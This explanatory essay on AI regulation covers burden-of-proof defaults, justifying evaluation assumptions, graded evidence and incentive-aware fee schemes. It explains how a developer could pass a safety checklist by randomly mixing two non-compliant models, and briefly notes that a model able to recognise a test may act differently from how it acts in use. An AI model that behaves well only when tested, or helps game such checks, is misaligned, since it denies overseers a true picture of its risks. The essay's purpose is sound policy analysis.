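One proposed default is that a developer may not deploy a model until it has shown that the model is safe. Suppose an overseer will tolerate a dangerous failure in at most one use in 1,000, and evaluators have had time for only 30 tests, all of which the model passed. A model that failed 2% of the time, 20 times the limit, would have about a 55% chance of passing all 30. If the overseer had to prove that the model was dangerous, the developer could deploy it on these results. Under the proposed default, the developer would first have to run about 3,000 tests.

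The developer is better placed than the overseer to produce evidence that a model is safe, because it has had the model longest and profits from releasing it. Requiring the developer to show safety also removes a reason to withhold information, since each restriction on access weakens its own case. If the overseer has to find the danger instead, a developer protects itself by giving evaluators a weak version of the model and little time. Drug regulation already puts the burden on the manufacturer, which must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

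Critics object that no AI developer could meet the standard. Nobody knows what would count as proof of safety for a model that people can use in millions of ways, so the rule might amount to a ban. Even medicines regulators, who have an established method in the clinical trial, face criticism for keeping useful drugs from patients for too long. A strict rule in one country could also hold back a careful developer while a less careful one elsewhere releases its model first.

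The critics are right if "safe" means that nothing will ever go wrong. Barnett and Thiergart make the more practical suggestion that developers be required to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, a developer would have to show that it has considered every way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous ones, and that testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

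Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for *misuse*, in which a person uses the model to do harm. Testers then only have to match the attackers, and the developer can give them better access than attackers have. Testers can't use human attackers as a standard for a model that might cause harm by acting on its own, because it might find methods that no tester has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart didn't know how anyone could justify the assumptions in that case, and METR's difficulties with Sol suggest that this was still largely true in 2026. Barnett and Thiergart would stop development of a high-risk system if its developer couldn't justify the assumptions, so under their version of the rule the objection is a serious one for the most autonomous models.

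An overseer can ask for different amounts of evidence for different decisions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, while grey-box access might suit a significant jump in capability and white-box access a larger one.

As with rough estimates, the standard should also depend on whether anyone can undo the decision. If the developer is running a trial with 50 known customers and can end it within an hour, passing misuse tests and monitoring continuously might be enough. Before releasing the weights, the developer should have to show that the model would be acceptably safe even without its safeguards. For internal use, it should have to show what the model can access and who would notice if it misbehaved. A developer that couldn't yet justify a public release could still run the trial and collect evidence, so the rule wouldn't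 be a ban.

Graded evidence could still turn into a long list of tests that found nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a system is safe should also say what would show that it isn't. An overseer could require the developer to state this before testing begins, so that it can't later dismiss a bad result as unimportant. For example, the developer might agree not to release the model if testers get past its safeguards within 40 hours.

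### Rules that a developer can get around

Testing alone cannot enforce some rules, even when developers bear the burden of proof. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that sees only a model's outputs. Each developer pays a fee to enter the market, and how much it may earn there depends on its model's test results. The regulator assumes that the model breaks the rules until the results show otherwise. The aim is for every developer with a compliant model to expect a profit, and for every other developer to expect a loss and so stay out of the market.

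If a bad model passes the tests with probability α and could then earn at most R, its developer expects to earn at most α × R. The fee C therefore has to be at least α × R. With a 5% chance of passing and €2 billion to earn, the fee would have to be at least €100 million. A test that bad models were less likely to pass would allow a lower fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if mixing non-compliant models never produces a compliant result (there is also a technical condition about borderline cases). Checklists often don't meet this requirement. Suppose a rule says that a model must fail less than 5% of biology tests and less than 5% of hacking tests. Model A fails 0% in biology and 8% in hacking, and model B fails 8% in biology and 0% in hacking, so both break the rule. If the developer sends each question to A or B with equal probability, the combined system will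 fail an average of 4% of each kind of test and meet the rule, even though neither model has improved.

The regulator can't fix this by adjusting the fees. If A and B can each expect to earn no more than C, the mixture expects the average of the two:

½ × E(A) + ½ × E(B) ≤ C.

So the scheme excludes the mixture as well. But an honest developer whose single model fails 4% of each kind produces the same test results as the mixture, so the scheme must either admit both or exclude both.

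The mixture can be harmful even though, on average, it is no worse than the honest model. Half the time, an attacker will get the weaker model, which fails 8% of hacking tests, and he can keep trying until he does.

A regulator can close the loophole with a stricter rule. If the average failure rate across the two subjects has to be below 2.5%, neither rate can reach 5%, and no mixture of A and B will pass. But the honest developer's model, at 4% in each subject, will fail too, although it meets the original rule. Singh and colleagues tried a similar approach on small image classifiers that identified birds. Their test also prohibited mixtures. A model that relied on the picture's background couldn't earn back its fee of 15, while a more reliable one reached the maximum of 250.

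The theory assumes that developers are rational and know how their models behave. A developer that doesn't know its model is dangerous will pay the fee and enter. The theory also assumes that test results fairly represent how the model behaves in use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

The loophole exists because the regulator can't see which model answered each question. With access to the developer's servers, the regulator could require the developer to name one version, test that version, and check that customers get the same one. It could then enforce the original checklist without excluding the honest developer.
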